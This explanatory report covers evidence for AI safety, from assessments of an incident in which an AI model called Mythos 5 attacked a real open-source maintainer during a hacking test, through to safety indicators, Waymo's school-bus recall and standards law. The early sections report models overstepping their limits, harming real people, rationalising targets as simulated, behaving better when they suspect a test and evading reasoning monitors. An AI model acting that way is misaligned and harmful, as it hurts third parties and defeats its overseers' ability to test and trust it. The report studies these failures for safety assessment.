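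This was the worst case, but there were others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with its generally available models were off, so the test shows how well the model's trained restraint worked alone, not whether the full product would have stopped the attack. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

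During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". This might have been an honest mistake about what was real, and AISI set out to test that explanation.

### Replaying the attack

A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software around it periodically replaces the history with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They ran the model from that point 25 times for each amount of added information. Another AI model simulated the result of every action, so nothing reached the internet.

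The extra information made no difference to the attack. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 went on to prepare or carry out an attack in all 25 runs, which supports a rate of at least 89% for this replay with 95% confidence. Yet when the team stopped at the same point and asked the model instead, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more than half the time, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise.

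The team then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs, which Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find concerning, but the drop from all 25 is just as informative. The explicit prohibition changed the model's behaviour far more than evidence that a real person would be harmed, which had hardly any effect. A developer who relies on the model to infer its limits from the facts is therefore using the less effective approach.

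Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 used a kind of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real.

| Argument that the maintainer was simulated | Share of Mythos 5's answers | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file of instructions for an AI assistant | 90% | Many human programmers use AI assistants |
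| The exercise must be solvable | 34% | It assumes that attacking the project was part of the exercise |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

Every bad argument the team observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This counts slightly less against Mythos 5 than it seems to, because the maintainer was real and there was good evidence of that, so arguing for the true conclusion left less need for bad arguments. A stronger point is that Mythos 5 used more bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

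Other models had milder versions of the same problem. Six of the seven models compared often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

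In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

### Better behaviour or better recognition?

AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each exercise included a tempting target that was out of bounds. AISI ran eight models through the exercises two to five times each.

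| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Reasoning described tool results as fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

The newer Anthropic models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct, and were better at identifying the test's purpose when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from better recognition of tests.

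Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs. By the rule of three, that would put its rate of attempts below 1% for exercises like these, or below 3% if the three runs of each exercise always end the same way. Both limits rest on the unproven assumption that the model would act the same way if it didn't suspect a test.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or out of bounds. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly described practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5's in the runs where it didn't attack. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 would find fewer obstacles, and GPT-5.6 Sol did attack in 7% of runs. An assessor who sees only the zero would miss this. The 8% score for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

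GPT-6 Astra's result is the hardest to interpret because its reasoning usually described the surroundings, correctly, as fake. AISI recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, and disagrees that the 32% shows nothing about how the model treats real people. The July incident supports AISI's view, since Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated while attacking them. GPT-6 Astra's attacks also broke its instructions, whether or not anyone could be hurt. Although the 32% is a poor estimate of how the model would behave in real use, it is a good reason not to rely on the model's restraint alone.

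If a model behaves well when it suspects a test, the result shows that it can tell what the testers want, but is only weak evidence that it will do the same when it thinks nobody is checking.

### What a replay can and can't establish

A replay is good at isolating causes. AISI changed only the summary, so it could show that information about the maintainer had almost no effect on Mythos 5's attack and that a direct prohibition had a large effect. The original transcript couldn't have shown either, because it records only one sequence of events.

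A replay is a much worse way to estimate how often something will happen. AISI's runs began when the attack was already under way, so a rate of 100% means that the model almost never abandoned it. The nine runs out of 43 are a better guide to how often the model started an attack, but only for hacking exercises with the internet on and the safeguards off.

Comparisons between models are also weaker when one model resumes another's transcript. Opus 5.5 might never have made the plans in a transcript that Mythos 5 wrote, and the mismatch might make it suspicious. A low rate of continuing those plans is encouraging, but the developer also needs runs that each model starts itself, such as the 100 exercises.

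Both kinds of run also depended on invented tool results. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay findings because the model recognised the simulation too often. Much of the analysis relies on the chain of thought of the model under investigation and on its answers to questions. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify either, though they couldn't have understood the incident without them.

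### Tests built from real conversations

Making a test more like real work can make it harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built scenarios that the models they tested couldn't reliably distinguish from real deployment data. Checking whether a model can make this distinction is useful for any test of this kind, but the check has to be repeated for each new model, since a better model may detect differences that the last one didn't.

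OpenAI instead starts from real data, using a method it calls deployment simulation. Researchers take a sample of people's conversations with an earlier model and have the new model respond in its place. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the sample included coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. According to Transformer, in about one task in 400 the new model did something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services or making up research results. The rate was far higher than for GPT-5.5.

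This is probably the best evidence available before release about everyday misbehaviour, because people really made the requests. But it isn't field evidence. The requests were written for the old model, and people ask for different things once a new one can do more. When the new model does something the old one didn't, the testers have no record of what would have happened next, so they have to simulate it. Rare harms may not appear at all. A sample of 100,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of containing a harm that occurs once in a million.

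Privacy limits the method too. Real conversations contain medical worries, company secrets and other people's names, and removing these can also remove the details that make a conversation look real. Using employees' tasks avoids some of the problem, but OpenAI's staff are not typical users. Privacy makes outside checks harder still. AISI and Anthropic agreed that, even for transcripts of AISI's own tests, only a few researchers on each side could see the full versions, while a larger group worked from redacted ones.

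### Searching the records

Developers can also look for failures that have already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, including the fourth case.

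Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is limited evidence that the search would catch others, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

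Monitoring live traffic in the same way would avoid the problem of recognisable tests, since the work is real. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by that reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the four incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

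A monitor could instead read the network's internal activity, which might reveal that a model suspects it is being tested even if it never writes this down. The developer would still have to show how often the monitor misses this suspicion, which is difficult without cases where the model is known to have suspected a test.

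## Field monitoring, software changes and when evidence expires

An assessor who approves any safety-relevant component, such as a driverless car or a hospital alarm, must predict from test results how it will perform in use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as reminders of how badly such predictions can go wrong.

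Even a small doubt about a safety argument can add more to the estimated risk than the argument's own figure does. In an example from Strigini (2025), an assessor is 90% sure that an argument is sound, and the argument's figure for the chance of an accident is one in 10 million per mission. If the argument is unsound, the chance might be one in 100. The overall chance of an accident on the next mission is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻², or about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt.

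Operating the system can reduce this doubt quickly. A system that fails once in 100 missions has only a 0.7% chance of completing 500 without an accident. After 500 clean missions, the assessor's doubt falls from 10% to about 0.07%, and the chance of an accident on the next mission falls to about one in 135,000. But if an unsound argument meant a failure rate of one in 100,000 instead, the same 500 missions would barely reduce the doubt.

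### Indicators tied to a claim

To test a prediction in operation, developers must decide what to measure and which result would prove it wrong. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines a safety performance indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety argument. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false. An ordinary performance metric lacks the threshold or the claim. For instance, how smoothly a car corners is a useful metric, but it may be unrelated to crashes.

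*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues) describes a detector that stops a robot arm when a worker comes near. Suppose its developer reports that it misses people in 1% of frames. This performance metric alone doesn't show whether the workers are safe. The developer might also claim that the detector never misses a worker for long enough to let them reach the moving arm. A safety performance indicator could flag that claim as false whenever the detector misses the same person in five successive frames. Kurzidem and colleagues assume that people walk at up to 1.6 metres per second, so at ten frames per second a worker could walk about 80 centimetres during those five misses.

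The monitor also needs a way to detect misses. If the detector finds a worker, loses them and finds them again, software can count the frames in between. A worker whom the detector never finds leaves no gap to count, so the claim would be false and the monitor wouldn't flag it. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) warn more generally in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that an indicator within its threshold doesn't show that its claim is true, even though a violated indicator shows that the claim is false. A separate sensor, such as a light barrier, would catch some of the workers the detector never finds.

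Runs of missed frames are a leading indicator, which can warn of trouble before anyone is hurt, while injuries are a lagging indicator. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, doesn't allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. Ratiu and colleagues suggest checking the indicators themselves by looking for accidents that no leading indicator preceded. Each such accident means the developer was measuring the wrong things or had set a threshold too loosely.

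One bad event doesn't always falsify a claim. Koopman and Kane point out that if a safety argument allows one incident per 100 million kilometres, an incident may be the one allowed, and the developer has to check the whole fleet's history to find out. The responses Ratiu and colleagues list for a violated indicator include lowering speeds, shrinking the operating area, grounding the fleet and changing the software.

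### Updating confidence during operation

Developers can also use an indicator to adjust their confidence in a claim continuously. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, do this with subjective logic, which splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three always add up to 1. With r observations that support the claim and s that count against it, they are:

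belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The constant 2 keeps uncertainty high when there are few observations. Herd and Heinemann's example is a network that detects traffic cones at simulated roadworks. A frame counts against the claim if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance, and the software updates the opinion after every ten frames.

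Suppose the opinion starts from eight good observations, which gives a belief of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.20. Ten more good frames bring the total to 18 and raise belief to 0.90. If one of the ten is bad, the totals are 17 good and one bad, and belief still rises to 0.85. It rises even though the system has just violated its indicator, because the nine good frames outweigh the bad one.

Herd and Heinemann think a violation should never raise confidence, so they add a penalty that moves some belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violation in the latest ten frames. In this example, that evidence is 1/12, or about 8%. The last row of the table assumes that the penalty moves exactly that share.

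| Opinion about the claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| After ten clean frames | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| After one bad frame in ten, without the penalty | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| After one bad frame in ten, with the penalty | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The penalty deliberately departs from ordinary probability, so a belief of 0.78 does not mean a 78% chance that the claim is true. The value is better used as an alarm level, for example to slow the car when disbelief passes a set limit. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only if a drop in belief persists, so that the system doesn't switch back and forth.

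Their monitor has two weaknesses that would matter on a real road. It counts a frame with no cones in it as a good one, so a long drive on an empty motorway would raise confidence in the cone detector without testing it. It also gets the true positions of the cones from the simulator. A real car doesn't have that information, so it can't identify the cones it has missed. The method that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose for automated parking avoids the second problem. It combines live measurements of light and weather with the network's own uncertainty, so confidence can fall when conditions get harder, even if nobody knows that the detector has made a mistake. But the size of the drop depends on what the developers knew about those conditions beforehand.

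### Releasing in stages

A developer can limit the damage from a wrong prediction by starting with limited operation. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how far each period of safe operation can justify the next. They measure operation in trips or vehicle-months and ask how likely the fleet is to avoid a mishap for a further period k times as long as the past one.

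Their simplest version starts from a probability P that the system has no dangerous faults at all. If it does have faults, suppose it had a chance x of getting through the past period safely. The chance of a safe future period is then:

[P + (1 − P) × xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P) × x]

Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest chance of a safe future period. For P = 0.92 and k = 5, that value is about 0.7. A faulty system with this value would probably have survived the past period, but it has only a 17% chance of surviving a future period five times as long. The overall chance of a safe future period is still about 95%.

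| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Initial confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |

In the bottom row, nearly all the confidence predates the first trip. Safe operation adds much more confidence when the next step is small.

A growing fleet uses up this allowance quickly. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years and accumulate 120 vehicle-months, enough to support another 600 vehicle-months at k = 5. The same five vehicles would take ten years to use that allowance. If the company adds ten vehicles a month, it lasts about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year, then ten, keeps the allowance above 15 months throughout.

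The first stage has no past operation behind it, so the case for its safety rests entirely on the initial confidence, P. With P = 0.92, the method guarantees only that the chance of a mishap in the first stage is below 8%, which is worse than the 5% allowed later. The developer has to justify P with other evidence, such as simulations, track tests and a simple, well-verified safety monitor. Bishop and colleagues think a vehicle in a mine or factory could plausibly have a real chance of being free of dangerous faults, but not a car on public roads. For a car on public roads, they instead use confidence that the accident rate is very low, which works only for a short early period.

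The method also assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same, so a summer of safe driving doesn't support a forecast for winter. One test car also can't sample every region where the fleet will later operate. A single mishap removes all the confidence the fleet has built up. This is reasonable in early operation, because an acceptably safe car should almost never have a serious accident so soon, but a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it is safe enough.

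### What an update does to earlier evidence

Driverless cars often receive new software, and each update may weaken the evidence from earlier operation. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, explain that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions of use. They find this too strict, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. But they occasionally do, and it is hard to say how much to discount the earlier record.

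The alternative is to argue that the new version is no worse than the old one, for example because the developer corrected a known fault and changed nothing else, or added an independent monitor that can only stop the vehicle. Neither argument is certain, and the first is particularly hard to make for a retrained neural network, since training can change all of its weights at once.

Salako and colleagues calculate how much such an argument can reduce the driving needed as evidence. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers in each of two cities, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers in the second. With no earlier record, the car must drive about 75 million miles there without a death. If the assessor is 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car than the first, a long record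 in the first can greatly reduce the miles required in the second, even to zero. At 80% confidence, the first city's record doesn't reduce them at all. The same mathematics applies to two versions of the software.

Even at 95%, a longer record in the first city eventually makes things worse. If the car has done billions of miles there without a death, it is probably almost perfect there. It could then be much worse in the second city and still be better than human drivers, but the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out that it is worse than they are. To avoid this result, the assessor would need evidence that links performance in the two cities more closely, for example that a car that is excellent in one is very unlikely to be poor in the other.

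Old evidence can count for much less than new evidence even when the software hasn't changed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with the share of difficult situations falling from 14% to 9%. Given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter situations without a failure count for only as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

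To make any of these arguments, developers need to know which software version produced each result. Salako and Muhammad describe logs that record the software version, the sensor inputs and the driving conditions for every decision. Without the version number, developers would average the old software's failures together with the new software's successes.

In another approach, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises some changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. But its original application can include a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, set out a protocol for making and testing them, and assess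 their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol.

For instance, the developer of a retinal-screening tool might plan to retrain it for a new camera and promise to release the new version only if it finds 90% of serious cases in images from clinics that supplied no training data. The main advantage is that the developer commits to the pass mark before seeing the results. But the FDA approves the protocol rather than each new version, so a weak test in the protocol would let bad updates through. The new version also starts with no field evidence of its own.

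### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has a good overall crash record and a well-documented failure around school buses. In December 2025 the company said its cars had twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published such a comparison in 2025. They counted crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and compared the rate per mile with a human rate calculated from police-reported crashes and traffic data for the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human rate would predict. Waymo's own staff did the analysis, but a difference that large is unlikely to come from small errors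 in the human rate.

Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week by October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That total is still well short of the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated are needed to support a claim about deaths.

### The school-bus failure

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses but driving on too early. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature for moving the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and it began to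 treat the car as blocking the school bus and needing to move.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known failure |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix across the fleet |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote worker's wrong answer |
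| 25 March | Another car passes a bus in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Very little is public about the testing. The recall report says the fix underwent "successful validation" but doesn't say how many school-bus situations were tested, what the pass mark was, or whether the tests were simulated. It also doesn't explain why testing of the August release missed the problem. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that in December, after installing the fix, Waymo met with the Austin school district to review the collection of data on buses' light patterns.

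The two-week rollout was too short to show that the fix worked. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If they meet 2,000 a week, the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault over about seven weeks amount to one citation per 1,200 encounters. Cars with the fix might have met 1,700 buses during the rollout, and the old software would have had about a 23% chance of passing that many without a citation. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would have taken about 30,000 encounters without a citation, or 15 weeks at the same rate.

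Waymo robotaxis continued to pass stopped school buses illegally in Austin after software updates. The school district reported five violations in November, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026), although some of those cars may not yet have had the fix. By late January, at least four violations had occurred since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another on 25 March.

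At least one of these had a different cause. On 12 January, a car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. Changing how the car gives way to buses wouldn't have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and then received the wrong answer. Testing the driving software alone wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

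In November 2026, NHTSA reported that a majority of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) stresses that the new query, which covers 2,895 vehicles, is not a finding against Waymo, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The majority doesn't mean the fix made things worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete. If the later incidents span the four months to late March, equal numbers before and after would mean the monthly rate had halved, and twice as many after would mean it hadn't changed. The total isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer, but the fix clearly didn't end the violations.

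### How both records can be true

Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents, so none of them appears in its crash rate. The behaviour could still be dangerous, because usually no child is in the car's path. If one illegal pass in 1,000 hit a child, two dozen passes would have about a 2% chance of causing at least one such crash. A good crash record is therefore almost no evidence about how the cars behave around school buses.

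Most of the record also predates the fault, since Waymo's cars drove their first 100 million miles before the August release. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 18 million more between mid-September and the end of the rollout, but only a tiny part of that was near a stopped school bus. The average over all those miles can be excellent even if one release fails repeatedly in one situation. Waymo has since filed recalls for cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)) and for driving at speed through motorway roadworks (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)).

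Waymo's comparison with human drivers around school buses is harder to assess than its crash comparison. The company says it is confident its cars do better, and points out that human drivers in Austin once committed more than 10,000 violations a year. On 12 January, six vehicles passed the same stopped bus, and only one of them was Waymo's. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the totals can't be compared without knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

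A suitable safety performance indicator would be the number of illegal passes per 10,000 school-bus encounters, counted separately for each software version. Waymo had some of the necessary monitoring, since it found the 22 September failure through its own field data. Cameras on Austin's buses detected many others. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release, the recall report's explanation is incomplete.

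Waymo could also have restricted its operation while it checked the fix. In November the Austin school district asked it to stop driving at times when children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused. Pausing for a few hours on school days would have removed most of the risk, whether or not the fix worked.

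## What standards and laws require of the evidence and of the assessor

Waymo's recall report described the testing of its school-bus fix as "successful validation" and gave no numbers. The standards and laws that apply to a product determine how much more a developer has to show, and to whom. A standard records what experts agree is good practice, and it is voluntary unless a law, regulator or customer makes it compulsory. European product laws are binding, but they mostly state a goal and leave the technical detail to standards. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard (one listed in the EU's Official Journal), authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

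### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when a car's electronics or software malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard from A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and whether the driver could prevent the harm. Higher ratings require stricter methods. At level D, the usual target for random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours.

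That figure covers faults such as a memory chip wearing out, so it shouldn't be applied to a pedestrian detector's errors. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) defines the other kind, a systematic failure, as one with a definite cause that only a change to the design or a similar factor can remove. A network that misses a crouching child will normally miss the child again if it receives the same image, so the miss is a systematic failure. For software, ISO 26262 prescribes methods rather than a failure rate. These methods, such as reviews and code coverage, work poorly on neural networks. The assessor for a level D hazard must be independent of the department that developed the system, but may work for the same company.

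ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a camera dazzled by low sun. Developers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose such weaknesses, and must show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They choose the acceptance criterion themselves, for example by comparison with human drivers. The standard doesn't require an outside assessor.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI. It requires developers to derive the AI component's requirements from the vehicle's requirements, manage the data throughout its life, and write a safety argument. It doesn't set pass marks either. The 95% and 0.90 in the stop-sign example are the example's own figures.

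Under UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, a valid argument must have evidence for every claim, and that evidence must rest on factual, objective data, as Herd and Heinemann summarise it. A claim that a detector works in rain would fail the first condition if nobody had tested it in rain, and the second if the test images were mislabelled. Neither condition specifies how much evidence is enough, so a developer with 100 clean runs and a developer with 30,000 could both claim to meet them.

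UL 4600 also contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes that developers must consider. These help because developers are most likely to leave out hazards they didn't think of. An independent assessor then checks the argument. The assessor doesn't have to come from an outside certification company, so a reader of a UL 4600 assessment should find out who the assessor was and who paid them.

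### General standards for AI and for neural networks

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that defines systematic failure, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions. It sorts AI technologies into classes by how far existing safety standards can apply to them. For technologies that don't fit those standards, it suggests setting separate acceptance criteria for creating, validating and running the model.

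ISO/IEC also lists reasons why such systems are hard to test, including the lack of a complete specification and limited test coverage. If a model continues to learn in use, its behaviour gradually moves away from what the developers tested. But a technical report contains no requirements, so a manufacturer can't comply with it and an assessor can't fail anyone against it.

Its successor, the three-part ISO/IEC TS 22440, should change that, since Part 1 is titled "Requirements". According to BSI, the British standards body, specialists in AI and in functional safety are drafting the series together. Progress has been slow. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024, and according to its schedule, the comment period for a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

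The ISO/IEC 24029 series is specifically about the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs like those in the verification competition. Developers can use it to state precisely what they proved, for example that the output stays the same when each pixel changes by up to two levels. But they choose that limit themselves, and the series doesn't establish whether it corresponds to the fog or dirt the camera will encounter.

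### Aviation

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to whole systems, not to software. Software developers instead follow procedures that are stricter when a failure would have worse consequences. Those procedures rely on tracing requirements to code, so they don't fit neural networks.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" to fill the gap. Under its 2024 concept paper, developers define the operating domain, show that their data cover it, and show that the trained model performs adequately on data not used in training. They also have to show that the version installed on the aircraft's computer still behaves like the one they tested. EASA began turning this guidance into formal specifications with a proposal in November 2025.

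The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It deals mainly with models that developers train and then freeze, so that their behaviour does not change after testing. Such standards are voluntary, but an aviation authority can accept one as a way of meeting its rules, and most manufacturers then follow it. The authority makes the final decision on certification, so aviation has a stronger outside check than ISO 26262 or UL 4600 provides, although the authority often delegates part of the work to the manufacturer.

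### Three ways through the Machinery Regulation

A detector that stops a robot arm when a worker comes near falls under the EU's Machinery Regulation. The regulation is binding in every member state and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA. It excludes motor vehicles, so a person detector in a car and one in a robot cell must comply with different laws even if they use the same network.

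Most manufacturers may assess their own machinery. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) requires third-party assessment for six categories. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle-servicing lifts. The fifth covers safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The sixth covers machinery with such systems built in, but only those systems need third-party assessment.

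The third party is a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for this work. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three routes a manufacturer can choose.

| Route | What the notified body examines | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Modules B and C | A sample product and its documentation; the manufacturer then ensures that production matches the sample | Series production |
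| Module H | The manufacturer's quality management system | A manufacturer with many products or versions |
| Module G | The individual machine and its documentation | A one-off machine |

The choice of module affects how strong an approval is as evidence about a particular model. Under modules B and C, the notified body examines a specific trained network, while under module H it mainly examines how the manufacturer designs, tests and documents its products. Module H is convenient for a company that often retrains its models, but it has the same weakness as the FDA's change plans for medical devices. If the company's test is poor, every new version can pass it.

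Retraining can also require a new assessment. Under the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), manufacturers must cover in their risk assessment any software updates they foresee at the time of sale. A later change that the manufacturer did not foresee, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, is "substantial" if it calls for significant new protective measures. Whoever makes the change must then carry out a new conformity assessment. This rule is easier to apply when someone doubles a robot's speed than when a retrained detector is slightly worse at finding people who are kneeling. The manufacturer has to notice the detector's decline and then judge whether the extra risk calls for new protection.

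The manufacturer has to document its risk assessment, its test results and the capabilities and limitations of any safety controls based on data. The regulation sets no detection rate and, like the AI Act, doesn't require a safety argument. Locherer and colleagues think manufacturers should write one anyway, because it would let a notified body check individual claims without retesting the whole system.

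Notified bodies need a new approach for AI components because their usual tests suit conventional sensors. A standard test might check whether a sensor detects a black cylinder. Locherer and colleagues warn that a network could learn the objects in a published test catalogue. It could then pass the test by detecting every cylinder and still miss people. Locherer and colleagues suggest that the certification body either collect its own representative test data and keep them secret, or supervise the project during development. They also report that notified bodies have not yet accepted any systematic method for assessing such components, and that there may be too few bodies qualified to do it.

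### Does "self-evolving" include a frozen model?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could mean any software that acquired its behaviour through machine learning, or only software that goes on changing after it is sold. On the first reading, nearly every neural network with a safety function needs a notified body. On the second, hardly any do, at least under this category, because the vast majority of deployed AI systems have fixed parameters (Intertek, 2025).

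Intertek, a testing and certification company, interprets "self-evolving" broadly. According to its *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, a model with fixed parameters may still be self-evolving if its training prepared it to respond flexibly to new inputs. This reading would bring certification companies more work, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make it wrong. The larger problem is that any useful control program responds to new inputs, so the criterion doesn't clearly separate a neural network from ordinary software.

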